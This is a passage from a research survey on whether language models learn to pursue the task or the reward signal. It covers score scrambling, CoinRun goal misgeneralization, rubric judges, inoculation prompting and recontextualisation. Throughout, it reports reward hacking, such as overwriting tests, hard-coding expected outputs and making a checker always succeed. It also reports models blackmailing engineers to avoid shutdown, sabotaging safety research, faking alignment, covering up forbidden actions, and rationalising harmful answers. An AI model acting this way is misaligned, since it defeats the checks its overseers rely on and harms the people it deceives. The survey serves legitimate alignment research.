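The studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey report accuracy, reward and rates of reward hacking. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a language model with a random or unreliable grader and then measured which reading of its reward the model learned.

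### Scrambling a score that the learner can see

Suppose a model writes programs while a display shows whether its current version passes or fails. The model can keep revising before it submits. In 20 of 200 episodes, chosen at random, the engineers swap "pass" and "fail" on the display. The training updates always use the true evaluation, which the model doesn't see.

A model that pursues the displayed score will submit a faulty program in each scrambled episode, because only a faulty program is displayed as passing. The table compares three equally skilled models, where a correct program earns a reward of 1 and a faulty one earns 0.

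| What the model pursues | Reward from 180 normal episodes | Reward from 20 scrambled episodes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct program | 180 | 20 | 1.0 |
| A pass on the display | 180 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A high number in the update | 180 | 20 | 1.0 |

The updates will therefore weaken the habit of chasing the display. A learner that reasons by Bayes' rule would abandon the display hypothesis very quickly. Even a forgiving version, on which the reward matches the display only 90% of the time, gives the whole series of rewards a probability of:

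0.9¹⁸⁰ × 0.1²⁰ ≈ 10⁻²⁸

The hypotheses "reward is a correct program" and "reward is whatever number enters the update" both predict all 200 rewards, so scrambling the display doesn't help distinguish them. As long as the true evaluation is accurate and the learner can't alter it, writing a correct program is the best way to get a high number into the update.

A flaw in the hidden evaluation would favour the second hypothesis, just as a covered camera favours the proximal reading. The scrambling also has to be unpredictable. If a slightly different font revealed the scrambling, the model could learn to chase the display except when it saw that font.

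Scrambling could still help against narrow habits. OpenAI's late o3 checkpoint followed hints in its prompt about what would be rewarded, and that habit would earn less reward if the hints were unreliable during training. Unreliable hints would also make the hint test harder to interpret, because a model might ignore hints it had learned not to trust and still try to please the real grader.

### Moving the coin

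Varying the environment has better experimental support. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the video-game agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. In the game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles. It earns 10 points for collecting the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end.

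When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still picked it up in many levels because it lay in the agent's path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained this way collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels. That was only 3.63 percentage points more than a program that moved and jumped to the right without looking at the level, and the agent may have done better just because it was more skilled at staying alive.

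Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced it further. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) read its graph as showing that 2% cut these failures to about a third. The commenter also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often when the coin was placed at random in more levels.

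Surprisingly, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough, even though ignoring the coin would have lost the agent little reward. An agent that only runs right collects roughly 55% of randomly placed coins by luck. If it misses the other 45% in 2% of levels, it loses less than 1% of its total reward.

The amount of variation needed depends on the game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) finds that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to pursue coins everywhere. In a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues first put the cheese in the upper right corner, then in increasingly large regions around that corner. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

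Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, ran experiments in three small maze games. Ordinary training taught the true goal only when that goal and the one it usually coincides with required different behavior in about 10% of levels in two of the games, and about 1% in the third. They also proved that ordinary training can fail when such levels are rare. If they make up no more than 1% of levels, and training stops once a policy's average reward is within 1% of the best possible, training can end with a policy that pursues the wrong goal in every level.

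The proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels. It looks for levels with high regret, where the policy earns much less than the best policy could. A mouse that runs to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary selects those levels more often. This led the mouse to pursue the cheese even when the cheese was outside the corner in only 1% of the original levels. The method worked less well in a game with keys and chests, where the algorithm had trouble estimating the best possible reward.

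### Why reward is harder to separate than a coin

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward signal reliably favours the true goal in the levels that matter. CoinRun satisfies this assumption because the game's program tracks the coin and rewards the agent only for touching it, even when the coin is not at the wall.

Engineers cannot separate the two readings of reward in the same way. They would need an episode in which doing the task and getting a high number into the update require different behaviour, and the update reinforces doing the task. But an update always reinforces whatever behaviour brought a high number into it.

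Engineers can separate the task from any one device in the channel, for example by covering one camera and taking the correct reward from another. That would count against a hypothesis that ties reward to the first camera, but the hypothesis that reward is whatever number enters the update would still fit every episode.

This may be enough for a simple game-playing agent, which, like the chess program, probably has no concept of anything outside its game. But a language model trained on text about reinforcement learning could easily form the remaining hypothesis.

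### When one proxy replaces another

A learner that loses one proxy may also move to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the length of a language model's answers. Reward models often favour long answers, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward while training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained four copies at each of three penalty levels, including zero.

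With the largest penalty, the average answer was 170 tokens long, compared with 204 without a penalty. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, which makes the answers sound more confident.

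They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer. The trained model may produce quite different answers from those in the set. They recommend measuring the trained model's answers and tracking features besides the one the correction targets. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none had enough reported evidence to show it had removed a bias without creating another.

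The experiment used one small model and a penalty rather than random scrambling. Its reward model was also flawed throughout, whereas the updates in CoinRun always rewarded the coin. Substitution is therefore a greater danger where engineers have no reliable evaluation to use in the update. Even where they have one, a model that can't rely on the displayed score might use another clue that the engineers left unscrambled, such as the wording of an error message.

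## Does stating the goal in words fix what the reward refers to?

No pattern of rewards can rule out the hypothesis that reward is whatever number enters the update. But developers can tell a language model what the number is for: "You get reward when the program works, and the score is only our way of checking." A language model already has the concepts of a working program and a score, so it can use this sentence in a way that a chess program could not.

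Developers can state the goal in words to the grader or to the learner. They might give the grader a rubric, which is a list of criteria that another language model checks when it scores an answer. The learner then receives only the score, so the words change what earns reward but can't directly inform the learner's reading of it. Words can do that only if developers give them to the learner, either as an instruction in its prompt or in documents it trains on.

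Some projects use the same text to teach the model and to grade its answers. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes training a model on invented documents about a constitution, which is a written statement of how the model should behave. The model is then trained on answers that follow the constitution. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks each answer against the constitution and supplies the reward. If a model trained this way behaves well, either use of the text could be responsible.

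### One coding task, two uses of a sentence

Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list, and the grader runs it on five test lists. The rubric gives weight 1 to passing the tests, weight 1 to comments that explain the function, and weight 3 to passing because the function solves the problem in general. The reward is the weight of the criteria that the judge considers met, divided by the total weight of 5.

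| Program | Works on new lists | Judge's verdict on the third criterion | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General solution | Yes | Met | 1 |
| Table of the five test lists and their answers | No | Not met | 0.4 |
| The same table, presented as a "cache of common inputs" | No | Met | 1 |

Without the third criterion, all three programs would get full marks. Adding it lowers the reward for the obvious table, so training will reinforce that table less. But the learner sees only the numbers 1 and 0.4, not the sentence, and these numbers fit "reward is a program that works" no better than "reward is a program that the judge accepts". The disguised table's reward fits only the second reading.

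Now suppose the developers also give the sentence to the learner. Before reading it, the model finds the judge hypothesis ten times as plausible as the working-program hypothesis. The sentence makes the working-program hypothesis a hundred times more plausible relative to its rival, so the odds are now 10 to 1 in its favour. Accurate verdicts leave them there. Then the model submits the disguised table and gets full marks. The judge hypothesis gave this a probability close to 1, and the working-program hypothesis gave it 0.01. The odds in favour of the working program become:

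(1 / 10) × 100 × (0.01 / 1) = 1 / 10

One rewarded exploit has cancelled the effect of the description.

Words can reduce this effect because, unlike a number, they can also describe the reward channel. If the developers explain that the judge misses half of all disguised tables, the working-program hypothesis gives the reward a probability of 0.5, and the odds fall only from 10 to 5. But the training update still makes the learner more likely to produce the disguised table in that context, whatever the developers have said about the judge.

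### The case for language

Describing the goal in words can help because a pretrained model doesn't have to build the concept of that goal from scratch. For example, "the tests pass because the program works" is a short hypothesis for a model that has read millions of discussions of software.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites earlier experiments that support this idea. Researchers trained a strong model on answers from a weaker one, and the strong model corrected some of the weaker model's mistakes. It recovered the right answers more reliably if it had first trained on unlabelled material related to the task, which presumably made the relevant concepts more prominent. But it also copied some of the weaker model's errors, and training most strongly favors copying the systematic ones.

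*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives another reason for optimism. It proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, a description of a conscientious programmer could evoke a whole character, including how that programmer would treat a faulty test that no one had mentioned.

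A description can also include reasons. The rule "don't edit the tests" is compatible with either reading, since editing the tests might annoy the grader. The reason given in "Don't edit the tests, because people will run this code where there are no tests" refers to something outside the reward channel. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic presents a document, written primarily for Claude, that explains the reasons for the values it sets out.

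### The case against

A written goal is also another signal from the people who control the reward. A model that optimizes for high scores would benefit from learning it, since it probably predicts well what the judge will accept. Such a model could explain the goal accurately, endorse it and follow it wherever the judge was competent.

Documents can even help a model pursue the reward signal. In the experiment on hidden objectives, Claude 3.5 Haiku used invented documents about reward models' errors to find new ways to get high scores from them. A specification that explains how graders will apply it could have a similar effect.

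The two arguments predict different behaviour only where the judge and the written goal disagree. A model that has read that the program must work, but knows that the judge accepts caches, can either write the general solution or submit a cache. Most experiments with written goals don't include this conflict.

### What a rubric rewards in practice

Evidence about words given to the grader shows how often such disagreements arise. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks a judge's score into three parts:

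score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias in the judge's scores, unlike noise that averages to zero, changes what training reinforces. For example, the judge might give higher scores to answers that are long or that include a claim to be correct. On this account, reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias term while true quality stalls or falls.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions, with a separate rubric for each question. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and others used the more accurate gpt-oss-120b. Three stronger models rechecked the verdicts, but their results didn't affect the training.

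At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. With the weak judge on medical questions, all three stronger models rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% later. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Many of the errors were mundane, such as passing an answer that met half of a two-part criterion or crediting a claim that the answer never made.

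Better judging did not fix the rubric's flaws. The researchers compared the original model with the one trained on medical questions under the strong judge. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise.

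About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is much harder to list all the ways an answer can be misleading or bloated. They found only a correlation between this imbalance and the decline in quality, and they trained each configuration only once.

One of their measurements compares the behavior the rubric describes with the behavior the judge reinforces. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, sampled ten answers to each question, and compared the probability of those answers under the same model with and without the rubric. If the two probabilities are close, the model already writes much as it would with the rubric in its prompt.

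With the strong judge, the probabilities kept converging until the end of training. With the weak judge, they stopped converging or moved apart midway through training, even though the judge's scores kept rising. The model was getting better at satisfying the weak judge without getting closer to what it would write if shown the criteria. This shows that a rubric seen only by the grader can stop guiding the learner's behaviour, though it doesn't show what the model pursues.

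*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing a random subset of the criteria from the reward at every training step, which is an easy but partial remedy. Removing 30% to 50% of them works best. Like scrambling a displayed score, this makes any particular flaw a less dependable source of reward, but satisfying the judge on whatever it checks remains a good policy.

### Describing the evaluator to the learner

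Evaluation-conditioned training gives the learner a written label about the grader with each training example. The researchers tested this in two small experiments.

In the first, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its editorial profile, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then asked for articles with the label "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training. Another model judged 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. The shuffled labels added the same kind of text to the prompt, so the improvement came from matching the labels to the articles.

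The original Llama model scored 82.0% without fine-tuning, though it refused more often. The method therefore recovered less than half of the score lost through the biased training. The experiment also used no reward, because the model learned by imitating articles.

The second experiment did use reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. The label described how suggestible the evaluator was, which the researchers represented by a number s between 0.5 and 1.5. Apart from some minor adjustments, the rewards were:

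| User's answer | Model accepts it | Model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

Rejecting a wrong answer gets a higher reward when s is below 1, and accepting it does when s is above 1. If the values of s are evenly spread, accepting a wrong answer gets an average reward of 1, the same as rejecting it, so the reward gives a model that can't see the label no incentive to be accurate about wrong answers.

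At deployment, the label gave the evaluator's suggestibility as 0%. The model's accuracy averaged 73.8% over nine runs, compared with 51.5% for a model trained without labels and 52.6% for the untrained model. In six of the nine runs, the model learned to use the label well, and in the other three it remained about as sycophantic as the original model.

Models from the successful runs also accepted more wrong answers when the label described a more permissive evaluator. They had learned to give the evaluator what it would reward, which is a proximal reading, and the developers got honest answers by describing an evaluator who rewards honesty. This depends on the model believing the label, so a capable model with better evidence about who was checking its work might go by that evidence instead.

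### Teaching reasons instead of cases

Anthropic's main published experiments on teaching a learner through words concern a different problem. In honeypot tests, a model works as an autonomous agent in a fictional company and comes across an unethical way to achieve its goal or avoid being shut down, such as blackmailing an engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of training data meant to prevent such misbehavior. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three honeypots.

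| Additional training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 cases like the test, in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar cases, with answers that discuss the assistant's values | about 3% |
| A larger set of such cases, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The researchers generated the answers with reasons by adding instructions about ethics to the prompt, then removed those instructions before training. The assistant behaves well in both sets of cases, so the difference comes from how it explains its choices.

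The advice data differs more from the test, because a user, not the AI, faces the dilemma and the assistant only talks about it. Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution as closely as possible. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as with no additional training.

Training on cases like the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the honeypots but did not reduce it on a separate automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

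Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. A large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Documents taught the constitution's contents better than question-and-answer chats with the same information. The researchers suspect that a model trained on chats may learn that the assistant tends to make things up when someone asks about its values.

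However, the models did not fully adopt what they had read. They gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

These results are good evidence that training on explanations generalises further than training on examples, but much weaker evidence about reward. Nobody scores the agent in a honeypot. Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour came from gaps in safety training, where the model fell back on what it had learned from science fiction, rather than from rewards that encouraged it. The explanations covered cases that reward had not. A model that had learned "graders like ethical reasoning" might also have done better.

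The benefit of the documents persisted after reinforcement learning. But the researchers tested this in environments that reward harmlessness, so the reward and the documents encouraged the same behavior. They don't believe these methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

### Documents against a few contrary examples

Testing whether words can settle an ambiguity requires training data that fit two motives equally well. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Midtraining here means training a model on documents after pretraining but before it learns to act as an assistant.

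Their models assign trading crews to voyages in an invented world. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter, which gives each voyage to the qualified crew with the fewest assignments that year and never mentions cost. Another set describes dispatchers who maximise profit by choosing cheap crews. After training on the documents, every model trains on 8,192 example assignments in which both motives lead to the same choice. The researchers then test it on assignments where the motives conflict.

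In a second version, they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the motive opposed to the one in the documents. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, acted on the motive from its documents.

| Documents describe | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| The charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

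The first column of results directly supports the case for language. The examples were consistent with both motives, so the documents determined which one the model learned. The second column shows that this influence was weak, since 164 short examples outweighed the 190 million tokens of documents the models had read. In the coding task, the judge's reward for a single disguised table outweighs the odds in the same way.

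The models' statements gave no warning of how they would act. In conversation, the two models that had read about the charter knew it equally well and were about equally likely to claim that they preferred rules to profit. Baines and colleagues compare this with Hacker-Opus, which Anthropic deliberately trained to seek reward. It took destructive actions to get reward but looked the same as an ordinary model in chat tests.

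Documents were also a poor substitute for examples. The researchers left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the example assignments, so the models knew them only from the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed these clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. The benefit shrank when the documents only described the two clauses instead of showing them in use.

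The experiment closest to the question of reward replaced the example assignments with reinforcement learning. Gemma-4-26B-A4B earned reward for correct assignments, which again fit both motives. Reading documents about the charter had increased charter-following by 34% with example assignments, but increased it by only 8% with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. After this reinforcement learning, models favored profit by a small majority whether or not they had read the documents.

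In a version with written reasoning, the model often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still chose the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues can't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. No reward had contradicted the charter, so conflicting rewards can't explain why the documents had so little effect. Profit may have been the easier rule to find by trial and error.

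These experiments are also limited because most conditions had only one training run, the task was simple, and AI companies may have better methods for writing and mixing such documents. Neither motive is a reading of reward, since a dispatcher who follows the charter and one who maximises profit both care about something in the invented world rather than the score.

### Does the effect last?

Other results also depend on the later training. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and added documents about AI systems that behave well. This reduced a measure of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Later training as an assistant weakened the effect but did not remove it. Baines and colleagues cite a less encouraging OpenAI study from March 2026, in which the effects of such documents tended to disappear once the models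 were trained to reason. The documents also brought no clear improvement on realistic tasks.

Anthropic's assessment has become more cautious since *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov and colleagues reported that their methods generalised surprisingly well. Seven months later, in December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both judgements can be true, since a method can carry over from advice to honeypots and still fail in the many other situations a deployed model meets. Lindsey also mentions cases in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

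Baines and colleagues' dispatch task could be adapted to test how models interpret their reward. One set of documents would explain that the score exists to check whether the charter has been followed, and another would describe dispatchers who aim for whatever the scoring program accepts. Reinforcement learning would then use only assignments that the program scores correctly. Afterwards, the researchers would tell each model about a flaw in the program and see whether it used the flaw. They could repeat the experiment with a few wrongly scored assignments in training to measure how many errors it takes to undo the effect of the explanation.

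## Does explaining away rewarded exploits in the prompt prevent reward-seeking?

Rewarding a model for submitting a disguised table of answers can cancel the effect of a written goal that asks for a working program. Developers can remove this conflict by changing the instruction instead of the reward. If the prompt says "make these five tests pass, even if the program works on nothing else", a model that submits the table has followed its instructions.

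Inoculation prompting adds an instruction like this during training to request or permit the unwanted behaviour, then removes it at deployment. The grader is still flawed and still rewards the model for exploiting the flaw.

### What the update reinforces

A policy-gradient update strengthens whatever in the network led to a rewarded answer, such as a habit of hard-coding, a tendency to please graders or a readiness to follow instructions. Under an ordinary prompt, following instructions would not have produced the hard-coded table, so the update mainly strengthens the other two. Following instructions does produce the table under an inoculation prompt, so part of the update can strengthen instruction-following instead.

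The same point can be put in terms of odds. Suppose a model finds "reward is for doing what the prompt asks" ten times as plausible as "reward is for whatever the grader accepts". The table then gets full marks. Under an ordinary prompt, the instruction hypothesis gave this a probability of 0.01, and under the inoculation prompt it gave it a probability close to 1:

- Ordinary prompt: 10 × (0.01 / 1) = 0.1
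- Inoculation prompt: 10 × (1 / 1) = 10

Inoculation stops the exploit from counting against the instruction hypothesis, but it doesn't count in its favour either.

A second explanation is that the model has to change less when the prompt has already made the trained answer likely. If the model chooses between two answers, training it to imitate one of them pushes that answer's score up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the answer's current probability. This factor is 0.99 when p is 1%, but only 0.1 if the prompt has already raised p to 90%.

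### Spanish, capital letters and hard-coded answers

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues favour this second explanation in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it picked up both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the model answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. When they inoculated against capitals instead, it still often answered in Spanish, but not in capitals.

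They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this on three datasets. On the insecure code, a prompt describing a model whose code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors did not. However, the inoculated models kept the narrow habit, such as writing insecure code, even without the prompt.

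Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) were also testing this idea and adopted the name at Tan's suggestion. In *Inoculation Prompting*, they trained the small model Qwen2-7B on programs that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct programs than it had before training, even though every training example was a hack. Unrelated instructions, such as not to use C#, worked much worse.

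Prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally worked better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the model had not learned to follow instructions, and no prompt made it hack. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often fail to bring out the unwanted trait, possibly because models refuse harmful requests.

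The method is also sensitive to wording. To reduce sycophancy, Wichers and colleagues told a model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the prompt much less effective. In preliminary tests, inoculation seemed to weaken with longer training, and two of the six models became more willing to misbehave when asked to. Developers also have to know what the unwanted behaviour is before they can ask for it.

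### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

Both teams trained models to imitate fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes itself, so a prompt that permits hacking also gives it more hacks to learn from.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested inoculation in 2025 in environments used to train Claude. Models that learned to exploit coding tasks there went on to sabotage safety research and pretend to be aligned. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), inoculation reduced this broader misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic began using it to train Claude. Ordinary safety training after the hacking was less dependable, removing the misbehaviour from chat tests but leaving up to 70% of it on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

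Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the benefit in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could get past by hard-coding the expected outputs or ending the program before the tests ran. Models that discovered hacking during training were doing it almost every time by the end. They also became more likely to resort to blackmail or frame a colleague in fictional scenarios. Models trained with a prompt that called hacking acceptable scored about the same in these scenarios as models that had never learned to hack. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

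These results concern what else a model does after it learns to hack, while *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures the hacking itself. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It can edit both the problem file and the file that checks the answer, so it can pass by changing the target or making the check always succeed.

The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these were hacks, which remained because the filter kept every solution that passed the checker. Reinforcement learning then raised the model's hacking rate to 96%. When the prompts during reinforcement learning included an instruction to exploit the loophole, the model hacked almost every time with the instruction and almost never without it.

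The model had learned to hack under one prompt and not another. This fits a model that follows instructions, but it also fits one that treats the prompt as information about what the grader accepts.

### Recontextualisation

Developers can also generate an answer under one prompt and train on it under another. This is recontextualisation, and in reinforcement learning it could work as follows:

1. The model receives an ordinary prompt x, or one that forbids the exploit, and writes an answer y.
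2. The grader scores the answer.
3. The trainer replaces x with x′, a prompt that permits the exploit.
4. The algorithm updates the model as if it had written y in response to x′:

θ ← θ + α · r · ∇ log π(y | x′)

The model hacks less often because the prompt it responds to doesn't include permission to hack. If it does hack, the update links the hack to a different prompt that allows it.

Dubiński and colleagues report that Azarbal and colleagues generate answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then train the model on those answers under prompts that permit it. This is meant to teach the model to behave well even when its instructions permit misbehaviour. According to Tan and colleagues, Azarbal's team found that this can reduce exploitation of flawed rewards in reinforcement learning. Wichers and colleagues outlined a version of this approach for future work.

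Changing the prompt between sampling and training also changes what the update does. In ordinary policy-gradient training, adding a constant to every reward has no effect on average. But if the model answers an ordinary prompt and is then trained as if it had answered a permissive one, a positive constant pushes it to answer the permissive prompt as it would the ordinary one, unless the algorithm subtracts the average reward first. This helps if the ordinary answers are honest, but not if they are already hacks.

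In a related method, Anthropic added permission for the exploits to the prompts of finished episodes, then trained a model to imitate those episodes. Dubiński and colleagues report that this did not prevent misalignment, especially on agentic tests. Changing the prompts afterward is therefore not a reliable substitute for using the inoculation prompt throughout.

### Penalties, filters and a small coding model

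Developers with a monitor that detects hacks have more direct options. They can discard a hack, so that it has no effect on the update, or give it a low reward, so that the update makes it less likely. Inoculation requires a description of the exploit but not a way to detect each instance.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 benchmark using Qwen3-4B, compares inoculation with interventions that target detected hacks. In one environment the model can overwrite the tests for its code, and in the other it holds medical conversations and gets part of its reward for sycophancy. The best interventions performed about as well as training without the loophole and caused no significant increase in hacking. But imperfect monitors and differences between training runs made the results less reliable.

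*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) uses the same coding loophole. The grader calls a function named run_tests and accepts the model's own version of it as long as it runs without an error, so an empty function can get full marks. The table compares training methods under three test prompts: a "Programmer" prompt, the default with no system prompt, and a prompt that prohibits hacking.

| Training | Accuracy, Programmer prompt | Hacking, default | Hacking, prohibited |
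|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 41.8% | 53.6% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 23.3% | 39.1% |
| Penalty for any departure from the original model | 40.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Penalty for departures under the default prompt only | 44.2% | 0% | 0% |

Inoculation reduced hacking only partly and lost most of the improvement in accuracy. Its results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points under the default prompt.

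The last method in the table trains the model under the Programmer prompt but penalises it for changing how it answers when there is no system prompt. It needs neither a monitor nor a description of the exploit. Surprisingly, it eliminated almost all hacking under the Programmer prompt too. The researchers suspect that the penalty made the model less likely to try the exploit, so reinforcement learning rarely rewarded it. If so, the method kept the model from discovering an easy way to get reward, and the result doesn't show what the model would do if it found one.

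Inoculation did much better in *Countdown-Code*, and the reason isn't clear from these experiments. One possibility is that Qwen2.5-7B had already seen the exploit in its training examples, so it could follow an instruction to use it from the start. Qwen3-4B never hacked before reinforcement learning, and a prompt can't explain away an exploit that the model doesn't yet connect with that prompt.

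Even in *Countdown-Code*, inoculation made the model solve fewer problems honestly early in training, and the model only partly recovered. Khalifa and colleagues also tried reducing the reward for a hack from 1 to between 0.75 and 0.25. These penalties suppressed hacking while honest performance continued to improve. Detecting these hacks only required checking whether the model had edited the files, which is much easier than recognising a subtle hack.

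Removing the hacks from the o4-mini solutions before any training worked best. The model then hardly ever hacked during reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of the problems honestly. This required checking every solution accurately, but only once.

The penalties also reduced hacking on a different task, HumanEval, which is a standard set of programming problems. After ordinary reinforcement learning, 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks, compared with 15% after training with the penalties. The models had learned to override the checker in the number game but hard-coded answers on HumanEval, so they had carried over something broader than a single trick. But these penalties, like others, would also deter a reward-seeker.

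### Behaviour behind a trigger

If inoculation ties an exploit to a prompt, similar prompts might bring it back. Dubiński and colleagues tested this in GPT-4.1 models that had learned to write insecure code under the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The models looked much better in standard tests but gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, such as an instruction to seek truth. The original GPT-4.1 did not give misaligned answers under those prompts.

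In another experiment, models were trained on examples in which the assistant answered personal questions as Adolf Hitler might have. Models trained without an inoculation prompt called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a question used a formatting instruction from the training data. Most models trained with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" did so rarely or never when tested without it. Restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. Some models also called themselves Hitler after the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which has the opposite meaning but uses many of the same words.

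A developer who tested these models only under ordinary prompts would miss most of the problem. The developer also can't practically list every possible trigger, because some share only a few words with the training prompt.

These experiments used imitation. Training on the model's own answers and including written reasoning, both features of reinforcement learning, seem to help. When GPT-4.1 trained on false answers it had written itself, the inoculation prompt later produced misaligned responses 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the answers. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% when the training examples included written reasoning and 18.4% in the basic set-up. The reasoning may explain the bad behaviour in more detail, for example by mentioning that the user asked for a wrong answer. Dubiński and colleagues think this helps account for Anthropic's better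 results, but they did not test reinforcement learning.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* suggests that a behaviour learned under one prompt tends to spread less to others if the model's internal state under the training prompt is far from its usual state as an assistant. When Qwen3-4B learned from examples of reward hacking under "You are a helpful assistant", it hacked about 69% of the time under that prompt and under others. With a penalty on changes to its default behaviour, it hacked 74% of the time under the training prompt but 11% of the time under others. Researchers can therefore mostly confine hacking to one prompt without giving the model a different goal.

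### Rewarding what the model's rules forbid

The opposite of inoculation is to teach a model not to use an exploit and then reward the exploit. *It's Just a Small Weapon* did this by training gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution with rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations, then rewarding it for breaking those rules.

In one experiment, models earned reward for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 training steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of these requests, compared with 60% for the versions trained on the constitution. After 120 steps, the two rates were about the same.

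The constitution had more effect on how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a makeshift knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers.

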